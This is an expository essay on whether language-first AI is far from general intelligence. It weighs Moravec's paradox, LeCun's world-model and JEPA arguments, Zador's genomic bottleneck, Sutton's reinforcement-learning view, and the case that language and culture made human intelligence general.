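# Animal and infant intelligence and Moravec's paradox as arguments against building AI from language first

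## The argument and the terms it uses

Cats, crows, apes and human infants handle objects, find their way about and seem to plan, all without language. The artificial intelligence (AI) systems of 2026 write fluently and solve problems in research mathematics, but no household robot can do what a ten-year-old child can. Some researchers conclude from this contrast that systems built on language are far from general intelligence, meaning competence across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Others reply that language, and the culture it carries, made human intelligence general, or that a machine can learn physical skills late without any disadvantage.

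The mathematical half of the contrast is very recent. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checking programs accept it. Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that a committee of five outside physicists,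 convened by OpenAI, also accepted a proof in November. One of OpenAI's models had proved the first part of the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind particle physics. Mathematicians do not yet know what ideas Claude's proof rests on, so it remains unclear whether the model built new theory or combined known techniques on an enormous scale.

Robots have progressed more slowly at housework. The French start-up Gobano Robotics claims that its robot folded towels through an 18-hour shift with a 99.5 per cent success rate, but the robot folds only towels and has 68 per cent of a human worker's output, according to Popular Science, in *Robots are finally folding towels*. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the home robot Neo through its chores. A person was also steering Tesla's humanoid Optimus when it handed out snacks at a recent conference in Austin, as IBTimes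 UK noted in *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away*. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that outsiders can try for themselves, so most of the public evidence consists of demonstration videos.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known researcher to draw a general conclusion from this. He told a meeting in Seoul that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world does not, according to the Korea Times article *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. When Elon Musk described the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old, "and let's not talk about cats", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate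 Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

### Moravec's paradox

LeCun's reply draws on an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed this difference to evolution, which has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than reasoning.

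Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a related point in *The Society of Mind* (1986), writing that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice the effort of choosing a chess move but not the effort of recognising a chess piece, so they misjudge which will be harder to engineer. The psychologist Steven Pinker applied the observation to AI research as a whole in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

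Pinker's wording makes the strongest claim of the three, since it implies that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes a much weaker claim, that how hard a task is for people correlates at best weakly with how hard it is for AI. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at finding the cats until the 2010s. The example illustrates the mismatch, but it also shows that computers can eventually do a task that was long hard for them.

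Moravec was also writing about a different kind of machine. The reasoning programs of his day followed rules that programmers had written by hand, and none had learned from a large body of human text. Applying his paradox to present-day systems extends his claim and needs separate evidence.

### Turing's two routes

The question of where to start building AI is older than the paradox. In the closing pages of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought would be easier than simulating an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain would contain "little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He suggested that the machine could start with a very abstract activity such as chess, or that engineers could give it "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English, with a teacher pointing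 at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and wanted people to try both.

Turing did not think the machine needed much of a body. It would have no legs and possibly no eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as proof that education can succeed wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could touch, move and handle things, so her case is evidence against the need for eyes and ears but doesn't show whether a learner needs a body.

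The developers of today's leading systems started with text written by adults and gave the systems no sense organs or teacher to point at things, which differs from both of Turing's routes.

### Terms

A *large language model* is a neural network that engineers train mainly to predict the next piece of text and then tune to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given "the cat chased the", the network assigns a high probability to "mouse" and a low one to "theorem". *Language-first AI* means building general capability on this kind of prediction and adding vision and action later. One example is OpenAI's model Astra. According to *Humanoid robots are coming*, in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI did not design Astra for the physical world, but it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when given a robotic arm and a video feed.

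A *world model* is an internal model that predicts the next state of the world from the present state and a possible action. Someone who moves a glass back from the table's edge before reaching across for the salt has used one. The difference from a language model is easiest to see in symbols. A language model estimates

P(next piece of text | all the text so far),

while a world model computes

next state = f(present state, action).

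The important term in the second formula is the action. A system that has f can try out several courses of action internally, compare the predicted results and carry out only the best. Most researchers in the dispute call this planning. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of outside reality and of its own possible actions, as 蒋 (2026) recounts in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese overview of the field. The same overview describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes between addresses but did badly when the researchers demanded a detour, apparently because it had learned what directions look like but had not learned a usable map.

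That result concerns one model trained on one set of data, and the two formulas are compatible. A network that predicts descriptions of events well enough might form something like f internally. Experiments are needed to determine whether large models do this. The term "world model" is also vague. In 蒋's account, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains that it has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody has settled what such a model must represent.

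*Intuitive physics* means everyday expectations about how objects move, persist, support one another and collide. If told that a glass was knocked off a table and asked what happened to it, a five-year-old will say that it broke, while a chatbot may write several paragraphs about potential energy and stress waves. Because both answers are correct, a verbal question is a poor test of whether the child or the chatbot has these expectations, so psychologists and AI researchers have had to devise other tests.

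*Grounding* is the connection of symbols or internal states to what they stand for. A child who has touched a hot stove connects the word "hot" to a sensation, whereas a model trained on text alone has encountered it only alongside other words. *Embodiment* means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and acts, as when a robot learns how heavy a cup is by lifting it. Lungarella et al. contrast this idea with an older view in cognitive science that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. On that view, the body only carries out the resulting commands, so a better body would make a machine more useful but not more intelligent.

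Writers often use these last four terms interchangeably, but a system can have one of the things they describe without another. A network that learns from video might acquire intuitive physics without a body, and a robot that repeats one fixed motion has a body but understands nothing. So when someone says that machines need "what animals have", it matters which of these they mean.

### The argument

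In its plainest form the argument has three premises.

1. Animals and human infants plan and understand objects without language.
2. Language models lack these abilities.
3. General intelligence needs these abilities.

Therefore language models are far from general intelligence.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to show that language models are not generally intelligent now. Premise 1 answers the objection that planning and physical understanding come from language, so that a good enough language model would acquire them automatically. If crows have these abilities, the abilities don't depend on language. But the three premises as they stand don't justify the word "far" in the conclusion, because a system might lack one necessary ability and be a year away from acquiring it. Whether the conclusion follows therefore depends on what "needs" means in premise 3, and people who use the argument mean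 at least three things by it.

On the missing-component reading of the argument, physical understanding is part of general intelligence, and a system without it will fail at a wide range of tasks. This reading leaves open when and how builders add that understanding. LeCun's claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, which IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, fits this reading. A language model that later learned from video and from a robot's movements would meet this requirement. The reading would be supported if systems failed at tasks that do not look physical, such as planning a project or giving legal advice, because they understood the physical world poorly. Broad competence without that understanding would count against it. If general intelligence is defined to include physical tasks, the premise is true by definition and no longer predicts anything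 about how a machine will do at science or law.

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence against a strong form of this reading than it appears, because mathematics has fixed rules and Lean checks every line automatically. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that success in such closed domains has often failed to carry over to open-ended ones, where reasoning relies on common sense. He suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. This suspicion is close to premise 3, although he rejects Moravec's paradox.

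**A necessary order of construction.** On this reading, physical understanding has to come before language and abstract thought, so text is the wrong place to start. Infants do learn about objects before they talk, and animals were moving around for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke. These facts show that one order works, but not that it is the only one, just as bird flight doesn't show that aircraft need feathers. The claim needs evidence that models which began with language and gained vision and action later keep falling short, and that the sequence is the cause. A single clear success would refute it. Astra's painting is a small step toward such a success, but it is a long way from a robot that can look after a kitchen.

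**A measure of remaining distance.** Some people treat the cat as a milestone and reason that if machines cannot yet match it, they must be a long way from matching a person. This is the only reading that supports the claim that AI has far to go, and it depends on Moravec's paradox being a reliable guide to what will be difficult next. Evidence for that would have to come from the track record of such predictions. Narayanan says that nobody has done the obvious test, which is to take a broad sample of tasks, score each for difficulty to people and to machines, and plot the scores. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, like noughts and crosses, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. Leaving those out produces an inverse relation whether or not one exists across all tasks. He adds that computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until around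 2012. Deep learning then improved object recognition very quickly, which shows that a wide gap in ability can close in a short time.

Comparisons between human and machine learning also depend on when the human's learning is taken to begin. LeCun often says that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about twenty hours. NDTV quoted an online reply that the seventeen-year-old had already had seventeen years of training. Counting those years, or the evolution that preceded them, considerably changes the comparison with a machine's training data.

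### Where the positions part

Three positions recur in the debate. LeCun holds that animal-level understanding of the physical world must come first, and that engineers should build it from sensory data using world models. A rival view holds that language and accumulated culture made a clever ape's mind general, so a machine trained on the record of that culture has started from the right material. A third, more modest position is that physical skill is valuable, but a system can reason, do research and run much of an economy's office work before it can load a dishwasher, and may later use that reasoning to learn how. The second and third positions are compatible. Each conflicts with the order reading of premise 3 but leaves room for a version of the component reading.

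The disagreements come down to questions that evidence can address:

- whether a skill's age in evolution predicts how hard it is to build;
- whether infants and animals really understand objects and plan ahead, or succeed by simpler means such as learned links between cues and rewards;
- how much of human thought depends on language, and whether people who lose their language can still reason;
- how much of human ability belongs to the individual brain and how much to what other people have taught it;
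- whether current AI models have intuitive physics, or only talk as if they had;
- whether robots lag for want of understanding, or for want of data, good hands and reliability;
- whether weakness in physical tasks drags down reasoning about everything else.

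## The case that animal-level understanding must come first

In February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, LeCun wrote that AI would have to reach "Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI" before it reached human level. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces the post and a 2024 interview in which he gave his reasons. He said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason a little, and that it reasons much better than the biggest language models. Several neuroscientists and AI researchers hold related views, but they disagree with LeCun about where animals get their abilities, and so about what engineers should build.

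### The house cat

LeCun chose the cat partly because of the size of its brain. He puts it at 800 million neurons, with about 2,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) for each one. He treats a synapse as the equivalent of a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that training sets in a neural network. The sum is

800 million neurons × 2,000 synapses = 1.6 trillion synapses.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, had 175 billion parameters, about a ninth of the cat's total. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all, slightly more than the cat's total. LeCun reasons that if the model is already as big as the cat's brain and still isn't as clever, size can't be the explanation and researchers must be "missing something conceptually big".

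This comparison only works if a synapse and a parameter are worth about the same. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log post, objects that a synapse and the branching cells it joins form a much more complicated system than a single parameter. If one synapse did the work of a hundred parameters, the cat's brain would be equivalent to 160 trillion parameters, about ninety times as many as GPT-4 has, and the models might simply be too small. But one of the blog's readers pointed out that much of a cat's brain keeps its heart beating and coordinates its walking, whereas a language model can devote everything it has to language and reasoning. That would give the models more capacity to spare than the cat, which supports LeCun's argument. Nobody has reliably quantified either correction, so the comparison can't establish that a concept is missing, but it does show that a large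 parameter count alone is no reason to expect a cat's abilities.

LeCun has not softened the claim as language models have improved. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" at the university that April. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he repeated the comparison with a cat in Paris in July. He also uses the example of a teenager who quickly learns to drive, and The Korea Times quoted him as saying that no "level five" car yet exists. That is a high standard, because a level five car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis that operate only in selected areas therefore don't refute him, although they do show that machines can learn a good deal of driving.

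He also has money at stake. His company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion to build an alternative to language models, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). He made the argument years before founding AMI, so the investment doesn't explain his view, but it is a reason to be cautious about his estimates of how far his competitors have to go. His forecast for his own approach is modest. He told the Brown audience that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

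### The four-year-old

LeCun's other well-known comparison is between the data a child takes in and the data used to train a language model. He estimates that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours, which is roughly 58 million seconds. If a child's eyes deliver about 1.7 million bytes a second to the brain, the child has taken in 10¹⁴ bytes in that time, as much as the largest language model has in training. The child has learned from this data how objects fall and move, without anyone labelling the scenes.

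LeCun argues that children and machines learn from similar amounts of data, but that the child's data is of a better kind. This differs from the common claim that children learn from far less data. His comparison counts bytes, which measure volume and not information, and one moment of vision is almost identical to the next. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but regards this as useful, because a learner can discover regularities only in data that contains them. Children who are blind from birth are a harder problem for the comparison. They receive none of these visual bytes and still learn how objects behave by touching and handling things and by listening to people, so a large quantity of visual input can't be essential.

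### Why text prediction may not be enough

LeCun's technical argument starts from the difference between words and sensory signals. A language model has a fixed list of perhaps a hundred thousand possible next pieces of text and can give each one a probability. A model can't do the same for the next frame of a video, because there are far too many possible frames to list. Even a tiny grey picture, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

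An engineer can instead train a network to produce a single predicted frame and penalise it for the error in each pixel. The trouble is that much of what happens next is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, nothing in the earlier frames determines what will come into view. Suppose that a certain pixel will turn out black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and that the penalty is the square of the error. If the network guesses g, its average penalty is

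½g² + ½(1 − g)².

Guessing black or white gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing mid-grey, g = ½, gives only 0.25, so the network learns to predict grey. Over a whole picture, the result is a blur that matches none of the possible futures.

Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one plausible future and filling in its details. LeCun thinks this wastes effort on details that are unpredictable and unnecessary. Someone who drops a bottle knows it will fall and may splash, but not where each drop will land. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts the present scene and the later one into abstract descriptions and learns to predict the second description from the first, so it can leave out details such as where each drop lands.

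The argument shows that engineers can't apply the method used for text directly to video. It doesn't show that text lacks the information a machine would need, since people have written a great deal about what happens to dropped bottles. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also disputes the inference from "prediction in pixels is wasteful" to "abstract prediction is sufficient". It argues that, for a given design and computing budget, the diversity of the training data sets the limit on what a model can learn, and that only the images, video and text of the open internet are diverse enough, so text remains part of the training data.

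### Planning with a world model

LeCun wants abstract prediction so that machines can plan. He told the Brown audience that almost none of the AI "agents" now on sale can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called "a very bad way to produce an action". Slides by LeCun (2022) describe two ways of acting. In the first, the system perceives a situation and reacts at once, as a practised driver brakes at a red light. In the second, it plans using the following procedure.

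1. A perception module converts what the sensors detect into a description of the present state, s₀.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state that the first action would produce, s₁ = f(s₀, a₀). It then uses that prediction to work out the next one, s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and continues to the end of the sequence.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which the slides describe as "discomfort", and the system adds the numbers up.
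5. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total.

The system then carries out only the first action of the best sequence (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2024). In the usual version of this method, called model-predictive control, it then observes the result and plans again, so one bad prediction needn't ruin the whole plan. A robot arm moving a cup past a jug might consider pushing the cup straight across the table or lifting it over the jug. The world model predicts that pushing the cup would knock over the jug, the cost module gives that outcome a high number, and the arm lifts the cup.

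The two remaining parts of LeCun's design are a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for the current task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that every module should be differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a small change to an action would alter the final cost and improve a poor plan step by step instead of guessing a new one.

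A simpler method is to guess many plans and keep the best, but it requires a lot of computation. With 100 candidate plans of ten steps each, the world model has to make 1,000 predictions before the robot moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, describes a system that plans this way, generating an image for every step, and notes that it can be quite slow. An abstract model should be faster, and there is now some direct evidence that it is. *LaLa-World* (2026) compares an abstract world model with one that generates images, both trained on the same kinds of data. The abstract model planned better, took fewer resources to train and produced each plan faster. But it also takes its actions as ordinary language, so although the result supports LeCun's view of what a machine should predict, it gives no reason to leave language out.

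Meta's V-JEPA 2 applied the approach to real robots. As summarized in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it what follows from a robot's actions. The network could control arms in two laboratories where it had never collected data, and it picked up and placed objects when given a picture of the desired result. The proportions fit LeCun's view that a machine can learn most of its physics by watching and needs only a little practice. Picking up and placing objects is still a very small part of what a cat does, and experiments would have to show whether cats plan this way.

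A language model may be able to fill the role of f. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that one can describe a state and an action to a language model and ask what happens next, though in 2024 this rarely worked without further effort. One can also have the model write a program that simulates the situation, then plan with that program. Software agents also need prediction less, because they can run code, read the error message and try again. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, so LeCun's point about agents is strongest where mistakes do serious damage or can't be reversed.

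### Instinct

LeCun's four-year-old had years to watch the world, but many animals have skills at birth or soon after. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. At 1.7 million bytes a second, the rate LeCun uses for the child, a colt's eyes would supply about 12 billion bytes in its first two hours. That is roughly one eight-thousandth of the child's total, and far too little to explain how it can walk.

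Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, concludes that most animal behaviour comes from brain wiring that evolution has encoded in the genome. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes. When mothers of one species raise the young of another, the young still dig like their biological parents. Other abilities combine instinct with learning. A young rat's brain begins to form a map the first time the rat explores outside the nest, so the capacity to make maps is innate. The rat still has to learn the layout of each place.

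But the genome can't contain a complete wiring diagram. Zador estimates a human brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Specifying which neuron a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹, so a full diagram would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, or 8 × 10⁹ bits, which is several hundred thousand times too few. Evolution must therefore have produced short rules for wiring a brain, and Zador calls this compression the "genomic bottleneck". He suspects the compression helps, since rules short enough to fit may be general enough to work in new situations.

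This puts Zador at odds with LeCun, who once compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) is the bulk and learning from rewards is only the cherry. In Zador's view, training a neural network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is misleading. Zador's argument doesn't rule out LeCun's programme, since enough video might substitute for what evolution provided, but it does mean that a cat's brain is not evidence of how much a machine could learn by watching.

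Zador recommends aiming for a mouse's intelligence before a person's. He argues that the gap between a mouse and a person may be much smaller than the gap between AI and a mouse, because the human brain seems to use no basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. He also answers the objection that AI needn't copy the brain, just as aircraft don't need feathers. A plane flies faster and farther than a bird but can't dive into water to catch a fish. Similarly, he says, people who ask for "general" intelligence want a machine that can do the particular set of things humans do, and such a machine will have to resemble a brain.

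Zador wrote in 2019 that neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and he expected such abilities to follow once the animal foundations were in place. Contrary to that expectation, language models have since become fluent and produced research mathematics without anyone first building a machine with the abilities of a mouse. His reply to the aircraft objection still applies to a machine that must do everything a person does, but it gives no reason to expect a machine with a narrower job to have trouble.

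*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), which LeCun co-signed, later turned the idea into a proposed "embodied Turing test". A robotic or simulated animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of its living counterpart. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up through fish and rodents to primates. The group thought a successful system might be straightforward to adapt to other species, even humans.

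*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes a practical way to compare animals and machines, using chicks. Researchers raise newly hatched chicks in controlled surroundings, give machines matching visual experience in a video-game engine, and test whether both come to recognise objects in the same way. Because the experience is the same, different results would point to a difference between the learners. This addresses the main weakness of LeCun's comparison between children and language models.

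In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a broader group (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) has since made the claim about bodies explicit, hypothesising that embodiment is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. Their main reason is that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body. But all those examples evolved, and evolution had no means of producing a mind without a body. They also allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that a body may be needed for the "actual" kind. Unless the two kinds would perform differently on some task, the distinction is only about what to call intelligence. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed to the report, would rather retire the term "AGI". He separates systems that automate economic work, which he expects language models to provide, from human-like minds, which he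 thinks will need some form of body and will not be language models.

### Trial and error

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), puts the case even more strongly. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, he told Patel that "if we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language "a small veneer on the surface".

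Sutton argues that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. He also argues that they have no goal in the world, so nothing in their training makes one statement right and another wrong. A squirrel learns from the results of its actions. Sutton's machine would do the same throughout its life, whereas LeCun's would learn mostly by watching.

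Patel asked why a language model couldn't serve as the starting point for that kind of learning. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad but in practice always has been, because researchers become attached to it and more scalable methods overtake them, though he admitted he was speculating about the cause. His reply is a significant concession, because it makes building animal-level understanding first a matter of research habits rather than a requirement of intelligence itself. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, a much larger share than the word "veneer" suggests.

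The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued for starting with simple animals decades earlier, partly because evolution spent so long on perception and movement. In the 1980s he built insect-like robots at MIT out of layers of simple links between sensors and motors. A lower layer kept the robot from bumping into things while a higher one made it explore, and no central model of the world directed them. Brooks thought that a robot could look at the world whenever it needed information and didn't need to store a copy, so he rejected the world model that LeCun considers essential. Some animal behaviour fits his view. Cornelia Fermüller, a computer vision researcher writing in the report by Fellous and colleagues, notes that animals often act directly on cues such as the time left before a collision, without building a full three-dimensional model. But a robot that only reacts to its surroundings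 can't compare actions before it takes them, as LeCun's design is meant to do.

### Growing up and scaling up

Other researchers want to keep language models but change what they learn first. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, contrast "scaling up", in which developers add parameters and data, with "growing up", in which a child builds complex abilities on simple ones. They take the simple abilities to be core knowledge, the early understanding of objects, number, space and other people that many psychologists attribute to infants.

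Language models have failed at tasks that small children find easy, and small changes to a hard problem can ruin their performance on it. Luo and colleagues suggest that the first weakness causes the second, because the models' advanced skills have no basic ones beneath them. They cite tests in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, came close to human performance at understanding other people's intentions, which children manage at six or seven. But it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do at three. Larger models did no better than smaller ones at this second task. These results are evidence that models of that period had uneven abilities, but they don't show that the missing basic ability caused failures elsewhere.

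Luo and colleagues consider three explanations for the gap. Humans may have inborn mental structures that the models lack. The models may have the knowledge but be unable to retrieve it, because no single passage in their training data states that a cup stays the same cup when someone turns it round. Or the order of learning may be the cause, since a language model encounters facts toddlers know and university physics all at once. They think the first explanation is unproven and that a machine may not need inborn structures. In this they differ from Zador and are closer than they might seem to Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should not build in their own ideas about space and objects.

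Their remedy is to turn psychologists' experiments into training data. In Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, a child looks at a model landscape and picks the photograph that matches what a doll on the other side would see. A physics simulator could generate endless versions with different mountains and doll positions, and a multimodal language model could train on them. The risk is that the model will learn only how to solve three-mountain tasks. To show that it had acquired the underlying ability, researchers would have to find improvements on problems that look nothing like the training examples, and ideally on the advanced reasoning that core knowledge is supposed to support.

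## The case that language and culture make intelligence general

If Zador is right that the human brain uses no basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks, something else has to explain why only people do science. Apes and crows have understood physical objects well for millions of years without developing science. Some researchers conclude that many animals share this physical understanding with people, and that general intelligence came from language and the culture it carries.

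*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that humans don't generally sense or move better than other primates. They do reason far better, and many researchers attribute the difference to language. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compares humans with their own ancestors. In Brain Inspired's *BI 164 Gary Lupyan* (2023), a podcast interview, he points out that people 50,000 years ago had the same brains as people today but no mathematics or science, and asks what reason an observer would have had to predict a moon landing. An unchanged brain can't explain the difference, and neither can language alone, since those people almost certainly talked. The later gains must have come from what people accumulated through language.

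The animal evidence also gives some reason to doubt that a cat has a simpler form of general intelligence. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a 2020 review, finds that many species are excellent at one kind of task and poor at others. It argues that skills such as tool use, cooperation and following a pointing finger evolved independently, each in response to particular pressures. If so, a machine with a cat's abilities might also be specialized rather than general.

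On this reading, physical understanding isn't sufficient for general intelligence, but it may still be necessary, because everyone who has learned a language also had a body and some grasp of objects. The human advantage may also come from something other than language. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that people are uniquely good at reasoning about relations, such as seeing that a glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot, and that this difference from other animals is too deep for language or culture to explain. The psychologist Dedre Gentner takes a middle position in *Mutual bootstrapping between language and analogical processing*. She holds that people have both an inborn talent for analogy and a symbolic language, and that each strengthens the other. None of these accounts attributes the human advantage to physical skill, but if Penn and colleagues are right, a machine would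 need more than a large supply of text.

### What a vocabulary contains

In *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) suggest that learning language may be what makes a system intelligent, whereas AI researchers have usually treated language as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent system would solve. They name two properties of language that could make a system intelligent. Language offers compact ways to represent ideas that are otherwise hard to think about. Many people also developed these representations over many generations, so anyone who learns a language acquires thousands of abstractions that others have discovered.

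Exact number illustrates both properties. Human infants and many animals can tell eight berries from sixteen at a glance, but not eight from nine, because their sense of quantity is approximate. They can also recognise a berry as a member of a kind. Neither ability includes the idea of exactly twenty-seven. In the account best known from the psychologist Susan Carey, a child acquires that idea roughly as follows.

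1. The child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" like a rhyme, without knowing what most of the words mean.
2. She learns that "one", "two" and "three" go with sets of one, two and three things, which are small enough to recognise by eye.
3. She notices that moving one word along the list always goes with adding one thing to the set. If a word stands for n things, the next word stands for n + 1.
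4. She applies the rule to the rest of the list, and every number word now has an exact meaning, even for sets too large to tell apart by looking.

A child can learn from the shared word that twenty-seven sheep, twenty-seven days and twenty-seven knocks at a door have something in common, even though they don't look or sound alike, and she can use the counting list to find out what it is. Twenty-nine English words (one to nineteen, the tens from twenty to ninety, hundred and thousand) are enough to name every whole number from one to 999,999. To invent such a system, someone would have to realise that every quantity has an exact successor, make up a fixed list of words and get other people to use it. Lupyan and colleagues think that few people, if any, could invent number words, although children learn them easily.

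A new word can also draw attention to simpler ideas. Christie and Gentner (2007) asked four-year-olds, eight-year-olds and adults to match sets of items, and gave some of them a made-up word for the example they had to match. In all three age groups, those who heard the word were more likely to choose the set whose items were related in the same way as those in the example. The word didn't indicate which relation mattered, so it must have worked as a hint that there was something to look for. The experiment doesn't show whether the participants kept the idea afterwards.

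The number example also poses a problem for language-first AI. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues in *Core Knowledge Language and Number* (2017) that children develop the concept of exact number by combining older systems, one for approximate quantity and others for kinds of object. Other animals have these systems too, but in her view combining them productively requires a language. If she is right, a machine trained on text must somehow acquire the older systems as well as language.

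### What language models add to the argument

Lupyan and colleagues find three results from large language models surprising. First, the models learned to write like people without the specialised built-in machinery that many linguists thought necessary for learning a language. Second, in the process they acquired abilities that were supposed to come before language. One is pragmatic inference, such as working out that "can you pass the salt?" is a request. Another is systematicity, meaning that a system that understands "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". Third, the models could do a wide range of practical tasks, from editing to medical diagnosis.

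The range of tasks matters most as evidence of general intelligence, because nobody had designed the network for each one. Lupyan and colleagues point out that tuning a model for such tasks works only if it has first learned from a very large amount of text. Developers have since added extensive trial-and-error training on mathematics and programming, so the most recent achievements are weaker evidence about text prediction than the earlier ones.

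Guessing the next word can teach a model a lot about the world. A model that has to continue "she left the ice cubes on the hot stove and came back to find" will guess better if it has captured the fact that ice melts. Over trillions of guesses, the easiest way to improve is to learn about the situations people describe as well as the words they use. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that the model learns a compressed version of the world as people see it. In his interview with Brain Inspired, Lupyan says that calling a model "just autocomplete" confuses how it is scored in training with what it has learned in order to score well.

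### From machines back to people

Lupyan and colleagues then apply this result to humans. A general-purpose network acquires a wide range of abilities when it learns language, and children are also general learners who grow up surrounded by language. Language may therefore give children some of the same abilities, and not merely express thoughts they would have had anyway.

Lupyan (2025), in *The Role of Language in Human and Machine Intelligence*, raises the obvious objection that a machine can reach the same result by another route, so the models may show what can be learned from text without showing anything about human thought. He replies that words supply ready-made abstractions, which should help any learner, and that there is separate evidence from people that language shapes the mind. Much of this evidence comes from people who have lost language or never had full access to it. The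 inference depends heavily on such studies, because the models can show only that it is plausible for language to have such a large effect on people.

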